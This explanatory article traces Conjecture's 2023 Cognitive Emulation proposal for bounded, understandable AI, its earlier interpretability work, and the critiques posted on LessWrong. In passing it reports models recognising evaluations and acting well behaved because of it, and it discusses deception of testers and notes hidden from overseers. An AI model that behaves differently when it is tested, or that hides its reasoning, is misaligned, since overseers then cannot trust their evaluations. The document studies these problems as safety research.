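# Conjecture's 2023 "Cognitive Emulation" proposal for AI safety

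## Conjecture's interpretability work and why it changed course

Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) is a plan for building AI that reasons roughly as people do, from parts its makers understand, so that its abilities stay within human limits. Conjecture, a London start-up, published the plan on 25 February 2023 in a post by two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. The plan is part of AI alignment, the field that looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. It replaced the company's earlier interpretability programme, which tried to work out what goes on inside existing AI systems.

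Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black formed Conjecture in March 2022 with five early employees. Most of the founders and first staff came from EleutherAI, a research collective that built open-source language models. In its announcement that April, Conjecture (2022) described itself as a for-profit company, funded by venture capital, over which the founders kept complete control. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, to arrive soon and to come from existing machine-learning methods. Their initial research directions included "scalable mechanistic interpretability", a theory of how language models behave, and the history of alignment ideas. The company's infohazard policy restricted staff from publishing research that might speed up dangerous AI.

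### Black boxes and interpretability

A neural network uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn numbers representing a picture or a piece of text into an answer. Thousands of simple units called neurons multiply the numbers they receive by stored weights, add up the results and pass them on. Programmers don't choose the weights; a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the answers improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody wrote that function, but when a language model picks one word over another, nobody can point to the line of code responsible. Engineers can see every number in the network and still not know what the numbers mean, which is why people call these systems black boxes.

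Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a model that deceives its testers may give the same answers as an honest one. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, and "mechanistic" interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms the network has learned. If it worked well enough, an inspector could check for deception directly.

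### The polytope study

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the natural approach of finding out what makes each neuron respond and building up from there. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and some prepositions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and the concepts overlap. On that view, the unit to look for is a particular combination of neurons, called a direction.

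Directions also have a weakness, because their meaning can change with the strength of the activity. When the Conjecture team scaled all the activity in a layer by the same factor, which leaves its direction unchanged, a network processing an image of a cougar classified it as a cheetah instead. The team's alternative started from how each neuron switches on and off. In the common design they studied, a neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the neuron's weights and b a constant. The neuron is off where w·x + b is below zero and on where it is above, so it divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. Two neurons with crossing boundaries make four regions, one for each combination of on and off. Within each region, called a polytope, no neuron switches, so the network reduces to a single formula, Ax + c, with A and c fixed.

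Each polytope has a code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ by a single digit, and the network usually processes inputs from neighbouring polytopes in nearly the same way. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of neighbouring polytopes, and tested three predictions.

- Small regions should each carry one meaning even where single neurons carry several. The team grouped similar patterns of activity with a clustering algorithm, and most of the groups did have one recognisable subject, such as DNA strings or a specific emotional state. Grouping by the strings of ones and zeros worked too. But directions found by a standard statistical method also turned out largely to have single meanings, which weakens the case for replacing them.
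- Boundaries should lie more densely between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. They did, by a small margin that grew in the later layers, and only in a trained network.
- When the researchers scaled activity up or down, the network's answer should have changed where it crossed a dense band of boundaries. This held only in part. The dense band appeared on scaling down, while many changes of answer on scaling up came where boundaries were sparse.

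The new description was more exact than the old one but much harder to use, because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues wrote that they were not sure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks.

### The November 2022 retrospective

On 23 November 2022, Conjecture's leaders published a retrospective on the company's first eight months (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" and described the practical usefulness of polytopes as "negligible". They judged interpretability research by whether it lets people do something concrete that they could not do before, and the polytope study did not meet that standard. They also thought they had spent too long polishing it.

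The interpretability team then replaced long projects with research sprints of about two weeks. Leahy and colleagues reported that the team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. One interim report from the sprints, with Lee Sharkey as lead author, covered sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's jumbled internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, in the hope that each number will stand for one concept. The method later became one of the main tools of interpretability research.

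The other change was to concentrate on one unifying agenda, because money was limited. The draft plan still included mechanistic interpretability, along with the study of language models, epistemology and the building of research tools. In a comment, Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, welcomed the candour and strongly seconded the call for short, unpolished write-ups. Another commenter, Alex Flint, was less sure about the sprints, because real progress in alignment seemed to him to have come from people who thought about the problem for a long time.

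### The reasons Conjecture gave in 2023

Three months later the company announced CoEm. The post contains no explicit argument against interpretability, so Conjecture's reasons for changing course have to be inferred from its other publications around that time.

Conjecture published *AGI in sight* on 18 February 2023, a week before the CoEm post. It put a "significant probability" on AGI in less than five years and claimed that any remaining obstacle would be solved within about six months once a company started working on it. In *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, a 2023 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Leahy said that by "AGI" he meant a system powerful enough to learn, do science and possibly threaten humanity's existence, even if some specialised tool still beat it at a given task.

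The rest of the argument concerned what people could know about such systems in advance. Nobody had predicted the many abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and users were still finding new ones more than two years later. Conjecture called interpretability "extremely nascent, and mostly empirical". It also made the stronger claim that "even perfect interpretability will not solve the problem alone", because more and more of what matters happens outside the network as a model interacts with the world. It listed this claim at the end, among points that readers might dispute, without arguing for it.

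Conjecture recommended working on a smaller problem. It had little hope of solving alignment in full any time soon, but thought "narrower sub-problems with tighter feedback loops" were promising, such as boundedness. A system is bounded if people can reliably put an upper limit on its abilities and possible effects before they use it. Conjecture did not say why work on boundedness should give faster feedback. Its reasoning was presumably that engineers can test today whether a system stays under a stated limit, but cannot test whether a future AGI will have good intentions. Read alongside the retrospective, this is mostly an argument about pace, since interpretability research had moved slowly and yielded little that anyone could use, and Conjecture believed it had only a few years.

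Leahy went further in a talk at MIT in March 2023, which he summarised that August in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023). He gave the talk after the CoEm post, so it is evidence of his own view rather than part of the announcement. He makes a technical argument and a political one. The technical argument is that an AGI will keep learning as it works and will move large parts of its thinking into its surroundings, so anyone who wants to reason about it will also need a model of those surroundings. Leahy adds that the AGI will reflect on its own thinking, so the investigator will also need a theory of learning and cognition.

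Suppose a language model works on a project for a week, starts each day with no memory of the day before, and keeps its plans in a text file that it reads every morning. Suppose too that researchers understand the network perfectly and can say exactly what it will compute for any text they feed it. They still cannot say what it will do on Friday, because that depends on the file, and the file depends on what happened on Monday, on the web pages the model opened and on any edits colleagues made to it. The first half of Leahy's argument, that knowledge of the network is not enough, therefore holds.

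Knowledge of the network's internals may still be useful. The notes are in plain text, which an overseer can read far more easily than a network's activity. A note also affects behaviour only when the model reads it, and the plan then passes back through the network, where good tools could detect it. The case is harder if the notes are in a private shorthand, or if thousands of programs write to the same files. *The limited upside of interpretability* raises a more extreme version of the worry, that the most efficient way to predict the outcome of an AGI's interaction with its environment may be to let it run. That would rule out long-range prediction from the network's internals, but not an alarm that goes off when a dangerous plan is under way. Bounded systems raise the same problem, because they can also write to files, and anyone who promises a limit on such a system's effects has to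 account for those files.

Leahy's political argument is that most mechanistic interpretability will make AI more capable without making anyone better at overseeing it, because the institutions that build AI have every incentive to use the gains and none to submit to control. He called the work of Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and said that for now it served AI companies more as "safety-washing" than as protection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey sympathetic to the field, also counts capability gains among the field's risks.

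Anonymous critics of Conjecture reported in June 2023 that many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, had left after the company changed course. The critics did not say why, but Sharkey, at least, continued to work in the field. He moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), written with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, set out what the field still had to solve.

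### The later debate over interpretability

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the fullest reply to Leahy's pessimism in an April 2025 essay, though it does not address Leahy directly. Amodei shares much of Conjecture's starting point. He thinks many of the dangers of AI systems come from their opacity, and he too sees a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, since AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Unlike Leahy, he thinks interpretability can win. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and it had begun to trace how they connect. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates the concept "Texas" before answering "Austin".

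In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others had to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years the field would have a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He also expected better interpretability to help people "set bounds on the range of possible errors". Conjecture wanted something close to this, but hoped to get it by building AI systems differently.

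He is more confident than his evidence warrants. He estimates that even a small model may hold a billion concepts, and a flaw that colleagues planted deliberately may be easier to find than one nobody knows about. He also said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which lends some support to Leahy's remark about incentives. Within weeks, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to yield insight into AI behavior, which they blamed on a flawed founding assumption.

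Nanda's change of mind carries more weight because he works on interpretability himself. His team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it judged its progress by how well the method reconstructed a model's activity. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he had not learned much from this. The team then asked what the method was useful for. It was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much cruder methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or alter.

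Researchers had just used one of those crude methods to fix a safety test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored as perfectly well behaved, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference so that they could test it properly again. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda had already judged the field's most ambitious hopes probably dead, though he did not think the work "completely doomed".

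Nanda's position resembles Conjecture's 2022 retrospective more than Leahy's talk. He now wants every project tested on a concrete task, and his team aims to check after two weeks whether an idea has produced results. He objects that researchers could not tell whether the more ambitious version of the work was succeeding, and he proposes to keep studying the insides of today's models with whatever tool performs best. His argument does not rely on thinking that happens outside the model or on companies' incentives.

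By 2026 Anthropic was using such tools on models close to release. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how its researchers examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that year, and detected an awareness of being tested in 8 to 17 per cent of cases. Leahy had doubted that this research would lead to oversight of this kind, although the company was inspecting its own product. The same investigation showed that being able to detect what a model represents internally is far from being able to control its behaviour. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal markers for security risks and unsafe code, hoping to make it less reckless, it became more aggressive, because those markers had helped restrain it.

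## What the February 2023 post proposed

In Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Leahy and Alfour said they aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An aligned AGI would reliably do what people want, even when they ask for the wrong thing. A bounded system only has to stay under a limit its makers know in advance. Leahy illustrated the difference that June in the podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (Clearer Thinking, 2023). If a user asks to be shot in the foot, he said, an aligned system refuses and brings flowers, while a cognitive emulation (CoEm) takes off the whole leg. He and Alfour thought bounded systems would be far simpler to build than aligned ones, and a useful step towards them.

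Leahy and Alfour's guiding image was a program that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are". A program can also play well for different reasons. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. A strong human player considers a few promising moves, looks some way ahead and can usually give reasons for the choice. If a program played well for reasons like these, other players could follow how it chose its moves and guess where it would go wrong. CoEm restricts AI in general to methods that people use, so designers have to give up other methods, however well they work. Leahy and Alfour explicitly ruled out a "multimodal RL GPT5", meaning a more powerful successor to the language models of the day.

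### Emulating thought without copying the brain

The plan has five elements, beginning with "logical" emulation, which reproduces the steps and results of human thought without the brain's physical workings. Programmers use "emulation" in roughly this sense when they talk about an emulator that lets a laptop run games written for a 1990s console, despite having quite different chips. Leahy and Alfour accepted either neural networks or traditional code as components, as long as each component's outputs matched what a human mind would logically do and it did not "leak". A component leaks if it does something its described function doesn't account for. For example, a component described as translating letters leaks if it also obeys instructions it finds in them.

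They compared this with Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that might read or write the wrong part of memory. Some jobs, such as working directly with the operating system, need operations that the compiler can't check, and programmers have to put those in a block marked "unsafe". As The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* explains, the keyword permits five extra operations and leaves the other checks on, so a programmer looking for a memory error knows which blocks to search. Leahy and Alfour wanted builders to put a similar mark on any computation they did not understand.

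Code outside a marked block can still make the block unsafe. *Working with Unsafe*, part of Rust's documentation, gives the example of a function that checks that a position is less than the length of a list, and then reads that position in an unsafe block. If someone changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", the program can read past the end of the list, even though the unsafe block is unchanged. Rust programmers deal with this by hiding the relevant data inside a module, so that only a small amount of code can alter it. A CoEm's builders would need a similar boundary around each neural network. This would be harder to build, because a programmer can write down the conditions under which an unsafe block is safe, but nobody knows how to do that for a large language model.

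### Keeping track of Magic

The second element is to use as little Magic as possible. Leahy and Alfour use "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how or why, which covers most modern machine learning and much of human intuition. AI companies generally give their systems new abilities by putting more computing power into networks they can't explain, which adds Magic. Leahy and Alfour accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted builders to record where they used it and why.

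This distinguishes a CoEm from an Em, the economist Robin Hanson's word for a simulation of a particular human brain. Some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, see Ems as a relatively safe route to AGI. They reason that a faithful copy of a trustworthy person should also be trustworthy, even though nobody can read the simulated neurons. A CoEm isn't copied from a person, so the evidence for its safety has to come from examining the system itself.

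Leahy and Alfour credited Olah, the research organisation Ought and, to a lesser degree, several others for these ideas. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes "outcome-based" systems, which developers train on final results alone, from "process-based" ones, which work in steps that people can understand and supervise. A CoEm would be close to the process-based end. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), Olah hoped that researchers would move to "deliberate design", improving models because they understood why they worked instead of trying things until the scores went up. He compared the existing approach to building bridges by piling up wood, where people who have never seen an engineer analyse a bridge may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one. Olah expected to reach deliberate design through better interpretability tools, whereas Conjecture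 hoped to build understandable systems from the start.

### Staying within human limits

The third element is to predict, track and bound what a system can do. AI companies can forecast their next model's average error in predicting text, which falls along a smooth curve called a power law as they add data and computing power. But the curve doesn't show which new abilities will appear as the error falls, so a company may train a dangerous model without realizing it. A "core hope" of Leahy and Alfour's approach was that builders who understood a system's parts could say in advance what it would be unable to do.

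The fourth element sets that limit at roughly human ability, because people have long experience managing one another. Laws and institutions rely on unwritten limits to what people can do. For example, a bank may require two employees to approve every large payment. The rule works partly because one employee can't perfectly imitate the other's voice or search ten million accounts overnight for a loophole. Leahy and Alfour thought ordinary laws would fail for AGI because nobody could ensure that it had such limits.

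Conjecture claimed that people know roughly where human thinking works acceptably and where the damage it does is tolerable. It did not claim that people are "inherently aligned", or that human thinking would stay safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

They also proposed a test, which is that any arrangement that relies on people should work much as before if CoEms replace those people. They called this a good way to tell a CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI", but gave no procedure for running it. In the bank, CoEms would replace both employees. Two employees often catch each other's mistakes because they think differently, but two copies of one system may miss the same ones. A CoEm could therefore fail the test without being any cleverer than the people it replaced.

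### Redirecting a CoEm

The last element is corrigibility, a willingness to be corrected, redirected or shut down. Leahy and Alfour described people as "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish". Workers will do many kinds of job for pay, and speedrunners put huge effort into finishing a video game slightly faster. They called this flexibility retargetability and expected it to come "rather naturally" with human-like thinking. They also expected to leave out most emotions, values and desires.

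They offered no evidence that the flexibility would survive without the desires. Their own example of paid workers suggests it would not, since pay redirects people because they want money. The examples are also better evidence that people can take on new goals than that they accept correction. A speedrunner close to a record, for example, may be very hard to interrupt.

Leaving out emotions also makes it harder to rely on existing laws. A footnote lists emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints among those that laws take for granted, and the threat of prison does not deter a system without fear. Leahy's account on Clearer Thinking suggests that the law can still deter the person using the system. He said that a CoEm has no personality or emotions, is not an agent, and needs a person to supply its goals. But this answer depends on the person staying in charge. Leahy warned against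 putting a CoEm inside a program such as AutoGPT, which runs a language model in a loop so that it plans and acts on its own. If someone did that and told it to build nanotechnology, he said, the system would no longer be bounded and the result would be fatal.

### An illustration: refund requests

Leahy and Alfour did not describe a working CoEm, so the following example is an illustration, not Conjecture's design. An online shop wants to automate its handling of refund requests and divides the job into five steps. Ordinary code does three and a language model does two.

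| Step | Done by | What the shop can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the day's emails | Code | The program processes each email once | That the sender is honest |
| 2. Fill in a form with the order number and one of six reasons | Language model | The form contains only permitted entries | That the model chose the right reason |
| 3. Look up the order and its delivery date | Code | The order exists and the shop has not already refunded it | That the shop's records are correct |
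| 4. Apply the refund rules | Code | No automatic refund exceeds £50 | That the rules are fair in every case |
| 5. Write a reply | Language model | The reply is short and contains no links | That it is accurate and makes no false promises |

The record of Magic would have two entries, one for reading the email and one for writing the reply. Each entry would include the model's version and the shop's reason for using it, perhaps that customers describe their problems in too many ways for fixed rules to cover. Each would also include the model's input and output text and the checks that followed.

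If a customer complains about a refused refund, an employee can trace the refusal to the rule that refunds are available for 30 days after delivery, and to a database entry showing that the parcel arrived 41 days before the request. If the customer complains that the model recorded "changed my mind" when the item had arrived broken, the employee can see the email and the model's choice, but not how the model got from the email to that choice.

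Leahy hoped for a more complete record. On Clearer Thinking, he said that a CoEm asked to write a program would also return a "causal reasoning trace" showing which evidence and reasoning led to each decision. Users could "double-click" on any part to see what it was based on. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could also explain its work, but nothing tied its explanations to what had happened inside the model. Leahy pointed out that if a user deleted one explanation and asked for another, GPT-4 would often give a completely different one.

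The shop can still limit the damage from the steps it doesn't understand. If the code stops after 100 automatic refunds a day, the shop can lose at most £5,000 a day through them (100 × £50), even if the model misreads every email or a fraudster tricks it. The shop knows this before it switches the system on. The limit fails if the model has another way to affect the outside world. A programmer might later start sending the model's notes to the payments department, where someone could act on them. As in the Rust example, a change to ordinary code would have made the system unsafe without any change to the model. The replies to customers are already a weak point, because a model that writes freely may promise someone a new laptop.

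The £5,000 limit comes from controlling what the model's output can do, so it holds whether or not the model thinks like a person. That control is easy when the output is one of six reasons on a form. If the job were writing software or doing scientific research, nearly all the value would be in what the model wrote, and a limit on refunds would have no useful equivalent. The builders would need to understand the model's reasoning, or replace most of it with steps they did understand.

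### The safety argument

Leahy and Alfour did not set out their argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. AI companies don't understand the systems they build, so they can't tell in advance when one will be dangerous. The authors argue for this, citing abilities of GPT-3 that users found long after its release.
2. Systems made mostly from understood parts can do useful work at a human level. The authors assume this.
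3. Builders who understand the parts can reliably keep the whole system within human limits. The authors assume this too, and say it is true "by the definition of the paradigm".
4. Within those limits, existing laws and institutions can keep the harm tolerable. The authors argue for this briefly, from society's experience with people.
5. A careful user can give such a system new tasks without making it dangerous. The authors expect this, by analogy with people, but don't show it.
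6. Bounded systems will be capable enough to speed up alignment research greatly, and they will be ready before anyone deploys the first AGI. The authors assume both.

If all this is true, people can use CoEms to work out how to align much more powerful AI. Leahy and Alfour hoped this would end the acute risk period, when someone could build uncontrolled AGI and nothing would reliably stop them.

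The appeal to a definition is the weakest part of the argument. Leahy and Alfour can define a CoEm as a system that people understand well enough to keep within human limits, but the definition does not show that anyone can build one. If a system exceeded those limits, they could keep the definition by saying that the system had never been a CoEm, but that would not make the people relying on it any safer.

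Leahy later defended the assumption that parts people understand are enough for useful work. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said he doesn't know how all of his computer works, but thousands of people had to explain its parts to one another to build it. In principle, he could question the engineers and read the source code without finding a step that no human could understand. He also argued that much of human thinking takes place outside the brain, in written work, tools and institutions, where it has to be simple enough for people to share.

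The host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and make their reasoning clear only when they defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He thought it would take about 50 years of research to reproduce human intuition in a form people could understand, and proposed to use language models for that part in the meantime, so the hunches would still be Magic. His example therefore shows that people can check a finished invention step by step, but not that a machine could come up with the invention in understandable steps.

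The timing is also hard to reconcile with Conjecture's other views. A week earlier, Conjecture had put a significant probability on AGI in less than five years. Conjecture itself called CoEm a "slower path", yet it had to produce powerful systems before anyone else deployed an AGI. The plan could still work if something delayed the other companies. In *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an interview published that April, Leahy suggested using CoEms to create enormous economic value and trading it for promises not to build AGI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes the offer he would make: "whatever you want in life, I will get it to you". But he could make that offer only once he had a working CoEm, so it could not delay the other companies while Conjecture built one.

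### Limits the authors admitted

Leahy and Alfour called their proposal "naive" in its title and described the post as a "signpost" for a new research direction. They withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. Outsiders therefore had no design to check the assumptions against.

The post used two chess programs to show how much more work the slower path would take. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is stronger than IBM's Deep Blue and in some sense simpler, while Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work. The comparison supports the point about effort but raises a problem for the rest of the plan. Deep Blue's designers understood how it worked, yet it still exceeded human limits, beating the world champion in 1997 largely by examining far more positions than any person could.

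The authors acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster. They aimed only to get from "everything blows up always" to "it is possible to not blow things up". They also said that nobody should leave a CoEm unsupervised to pursue humanity's interests. The main text says CoEms would "limit" systems from becoming too intelligent or general, but a footnote corrects this to "allow the user to limit", which leaves the user free to remove the limit. In the April interview, as quoted in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, Leahy said he expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables", and that its safety case would then no longer hold.

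Leahy and Alfour wanted to stop building ever larger black boxes, but they expected a "massive amount of alignment insights" from studying existing models and wanted researchers to exhaust those insights before developing more powerful models. Such work could also improve a CoEm that used language models. In the refund system, a reliable way to see why the model chose "changed my mind" would let the employee follow the trail further.

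## How readers responded in 2023

Conjecture posted its proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish plans and criticise one another's. Most commenters shared Conjecture's distrust of black-box AI, and several liked the idea. Their most common complaint was that the post gave too little information to judge the proposal.

### A goal without a method

Commenter Garrett Baker asked for a concrete research path. He wrote that the plan sounded fine in principle, but he would bet that alignment problems would appear once somebody tried to carry it out. Another reader guessed that Conjecture meant to use mechanistic interpretability to explain one subsystem of a language model after another until little Magic remained. That would have taken the company back to the research it was leaving. The same reader doubted that it would get far, because the one result they had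 studied closely gave a clear match only for a single-layer network and a simple linear task. Someone else called the post a wish, saying that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were an instruction researchers could act on, there would not be much of an alignment problem left.

Three readers spent a few hours on the proposal and published their doubts on 9 March 2023 as *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. They asked what the building blocks were, which past work had produced powerful systems that people could understand, and how Conjecture would reduce Magic, since reducing it seemed to them central to the plan.

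They also asked how anyone would predict what a system might do later, even if people understood it. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but not what the child will be able to do at thirty. One of the three thought it would be useful to predict how fast a system's error rate on a task falls with practice, and expected this to be about as hard for an understandable AI as for any other. These doubts bear on Conjecture's central hope, which is to know in advance what a CoEm will be unable to do. Builders could avoid part of the problem by stopping the system from learning after they had tested it. But the system would then be much less useful for research, which mostly involves learning things nobody knew before.

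Leahy thanked the three for "great questions" and said Conjecture planned to answer them in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Mikhail Samin later asked whether that was still the plan. LessWrong's page *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies* shows no answer to Samin and no reply by Leahy in the original thread. Leahy discussed some of the questions in interviews that spring and summer.

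The thread also contained a good defence of publishing an unfinished plan. One critic had argued that a small organisation does most good by making parts that others can use, such as interpretability tools, whereas CoEm would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. A supporter replied that since nobody knows how to solve alignment, an idea deserves credit simply for being different from everyone else's and not obviously bad. Researchers tend to neglect projects that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal, which is a reason for somebody to try CoEm. But people working on such a project still need a way to tell whether it is failing, and outsiders had no way to tell without an example of an experiment.

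### People as the standard of safety

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI alignment for many years, rejected Conjecture's claim that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems at a human level. He argued that the companies racing to build dangerous AI were staffed by people with ordinary human abilities, and noted that Microsoft's chief executive had just said he wanted everyone to know that his company had made Google "dance". Dai also pointed out that Conjecture was withholding technical details because other companies were racing, and asked how that was compatible with its confidence in human institutions.

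One reader offered the modest defence that, unlike in Victorian times, food companies do not routinely and knowingly poison their customers, and medicine does more good than harm. Another replied that food companies had begun adding sesame, an allergen, to their products so that nobody could blame them for failing to keep it out.

Conjecture needed only the modest version of its claim, that the harm people do is usually survivable, and the history of food and medicine supports it. Dai's example is still a serious problem for the proposal, because ordinary people working under existing laws had produced the race that CoEm was supposed to end. By Conjecture's own test, a company that replaced its staff with CoEms should behave much as it did before, so it would presumably keep racing. Another commenter similarly wrote that the plan added more "brain-power" to the engine without fixing the engine.

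One reader, a reasonable club chess player, questioned whether human thought was any less mysterious than a neural network. They said they looked no further ahead than they had as a beginner. Nearly all their improvement had come from an intuition about which moves and positions were good, which they had trained by solving puzzles and playing games. They could not explain this intuition to anyone else. AlphaZero seemed to them to play the same way, with a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search that looks ahead. Learning how it worked had made them expect AI to kill people sooner, in their parents' generation rather than their children's.

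If this player is right, AlphaZero is already "good at chess for the same reasons humans are", and it is far stronger than any human. A program restricted to the reasoning that players can put into words would be understandable, as Conjecture wants, but might play like a beginner. On Clearer Thinking, Leahy suggested leaving intuition to language models for now. The builders would then at least know where the Magic was, but in chess most of the program's skill would come from it.

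Human ability is also hard to use as a limit because it changes. One reader noted that people were bad at arithmetic until they had a place-value number system, and then became surprisingly good at it. People can learn tricks that look like magic to others, so a system confined to human methods might still find one that its overseers could not follow. The same reader wanted people to work out how to correct a CoEm before anyone built one.

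*Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* raised a related doubt about whether people are good models for a system that users can redirect. A dictator can make citizens obey, but often changes only their incentives, and they may return to their old aims when nobody is watching. Changing the goals of an equally clever and powerful neighbour is harder still. If Conjecture meant only that people will do different jobs when asked, the three authors did not see why that was an important safety property.

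One long comment argued that designers should aim for something better than people from the start, because people are hard to understand, slow to change their minds, easily misled and often unethical. Another reader replied that the average person did not matter, because if some people or groups are trustworthy and clear, some CoEms could be too. This reply shows that such a system is possible in principle, but it does not explain how its builders would recognise one.

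A commenter with a background in neuroscience gave the more practical reply that engineers can read and edit every connection in an artificial system, wipe its memory, restore an earlier version and run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which they can do with an employee. These are real advantages, but engineers have the same access to an ordinary language model and still cannot explain it.

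### Understood parts and the whole system

The long comment also challenged the assumption that a system made of understandable parts will itself be understandable. Its writer took CoEm to mean a set of fairly small AI components that would produce general intelligence by interacting, and compared it with the "open agency" model recently described by Eric Drexler, who is best known for his work on nanotechnology. In Drexler's model, separate AI systems would suggest, assess and carry out plans, while people made the important choices. The commenter thought Drexler and Conjecture both assumed that such a division would make AI easier to understand and redirect. The commenter argued that designers would have to show this for each system, and that printing out its plans doesn't make a system interpretable.

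For example, suppose two online booksellers sell the same book, and each lets a program set its price once a day. The first program sets its price 1 per cent below the second seller's. The second sets its price 25 per cent above the first seller's, because its owner has no copy and would have to buy one from the first seller to fill an order. Each rule takes one line and anybody can understand it. Together they multiply the price by about 1.24 (0.99 × 1.25) every day, so a £20 book costs roughly £12,000 after 30 days.

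A programmer who looked at both rules together could have predicted this. That supports CoEm, because nobody could make such a calculation for two large neural networks. But the programmer would have learned nothing about the combination by checking each rule separately. A system with hundreds of parts has far more combinations, and some of the parts would be language models that nobody can reduce to a rule.

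*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, posted on 24 April, suggested a way to make the connections easier to check. The builders could leave computer code out of the training of the model that plans the work. When that model needed a program, it would have to write a specification in plain English, and a person or a second, specialised model would build the program from it. An overseer could read every request, and checking work is often much easier than producing it. This would catch a planner that openly asked for something dangerous, but it would be less effective against requests that were each harmless and only dangerous in combination.

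### Speed and numbers

A reader who had heard about the plan from a Conjecture employee thought it would fail however the company used it. One CoEm working at human speed would be like one extra employee, and the reader argued that if one person of ordinary ability could solve the alignment problem, somebody would already have done so. A thousand CoEms working a thousand times faster would be a completely different system with its own dangers. They would do a million days' work every day, or about 2,700 years' worth, and no law or institution has ever had to deal with a workforce like that.

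*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, posted on 11 April 2023, argued that even one copy would break unwritten human limits. A person takes hours to write a long text and may take a week to answer an email, while a CoEm would do either in seconds. The post gave the example of protest in an authoritarian country, where a large protest usually has to grow from a small one that the police can break up while people are still contacting each other. If CoEms could organise a crowd almost instantly, such governments might become much less stable. That might be good, but the people who wrote the country's laws had not thought about how quickly people can coordinate, because they had never needed to.

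One supporter thought the human limit would be easy to put into law as a rule that an AI may not do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. The rule restricts the kind of work but not the amount. A campaign can pay someone to write a personal letter to a voter, so the rule would also allow a CoEm to write ten million of them in a morning.

Conjecture could have limited speed and numbers as well as intelligence. A laboratory might run fifty CoEms at human pace for much less than fifty salaries, and its managers could supervise them roughly as they supervise people. This would avoid both halves of the dilemma, but it would provide cheaper labour rather than a new kind of researcher. Every user would also have to accept a restriction that slowed the product. Even sympathetic readers had more ambitious uses in mind. One hoped that CoEms could serve as a digital police force that detected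 and stopped rogue AGI, giving people decades to work on alignment. Monitoring the world's computers would probably require the huge numbers of fast copies that worried the critics.

### Time and competition

The commenter who wrote most about timing agreed that something like CoEm was the best route to safe AGI. They had considered a similar project when they thought AGI was about 20 years away. By 2023 they expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five years, and thought Conjecture's project would take 10 to 15 years. They estimated that Conjecture, which had raised about $10 million, would need hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and hundreds or thousands of people to finish in two or three years.

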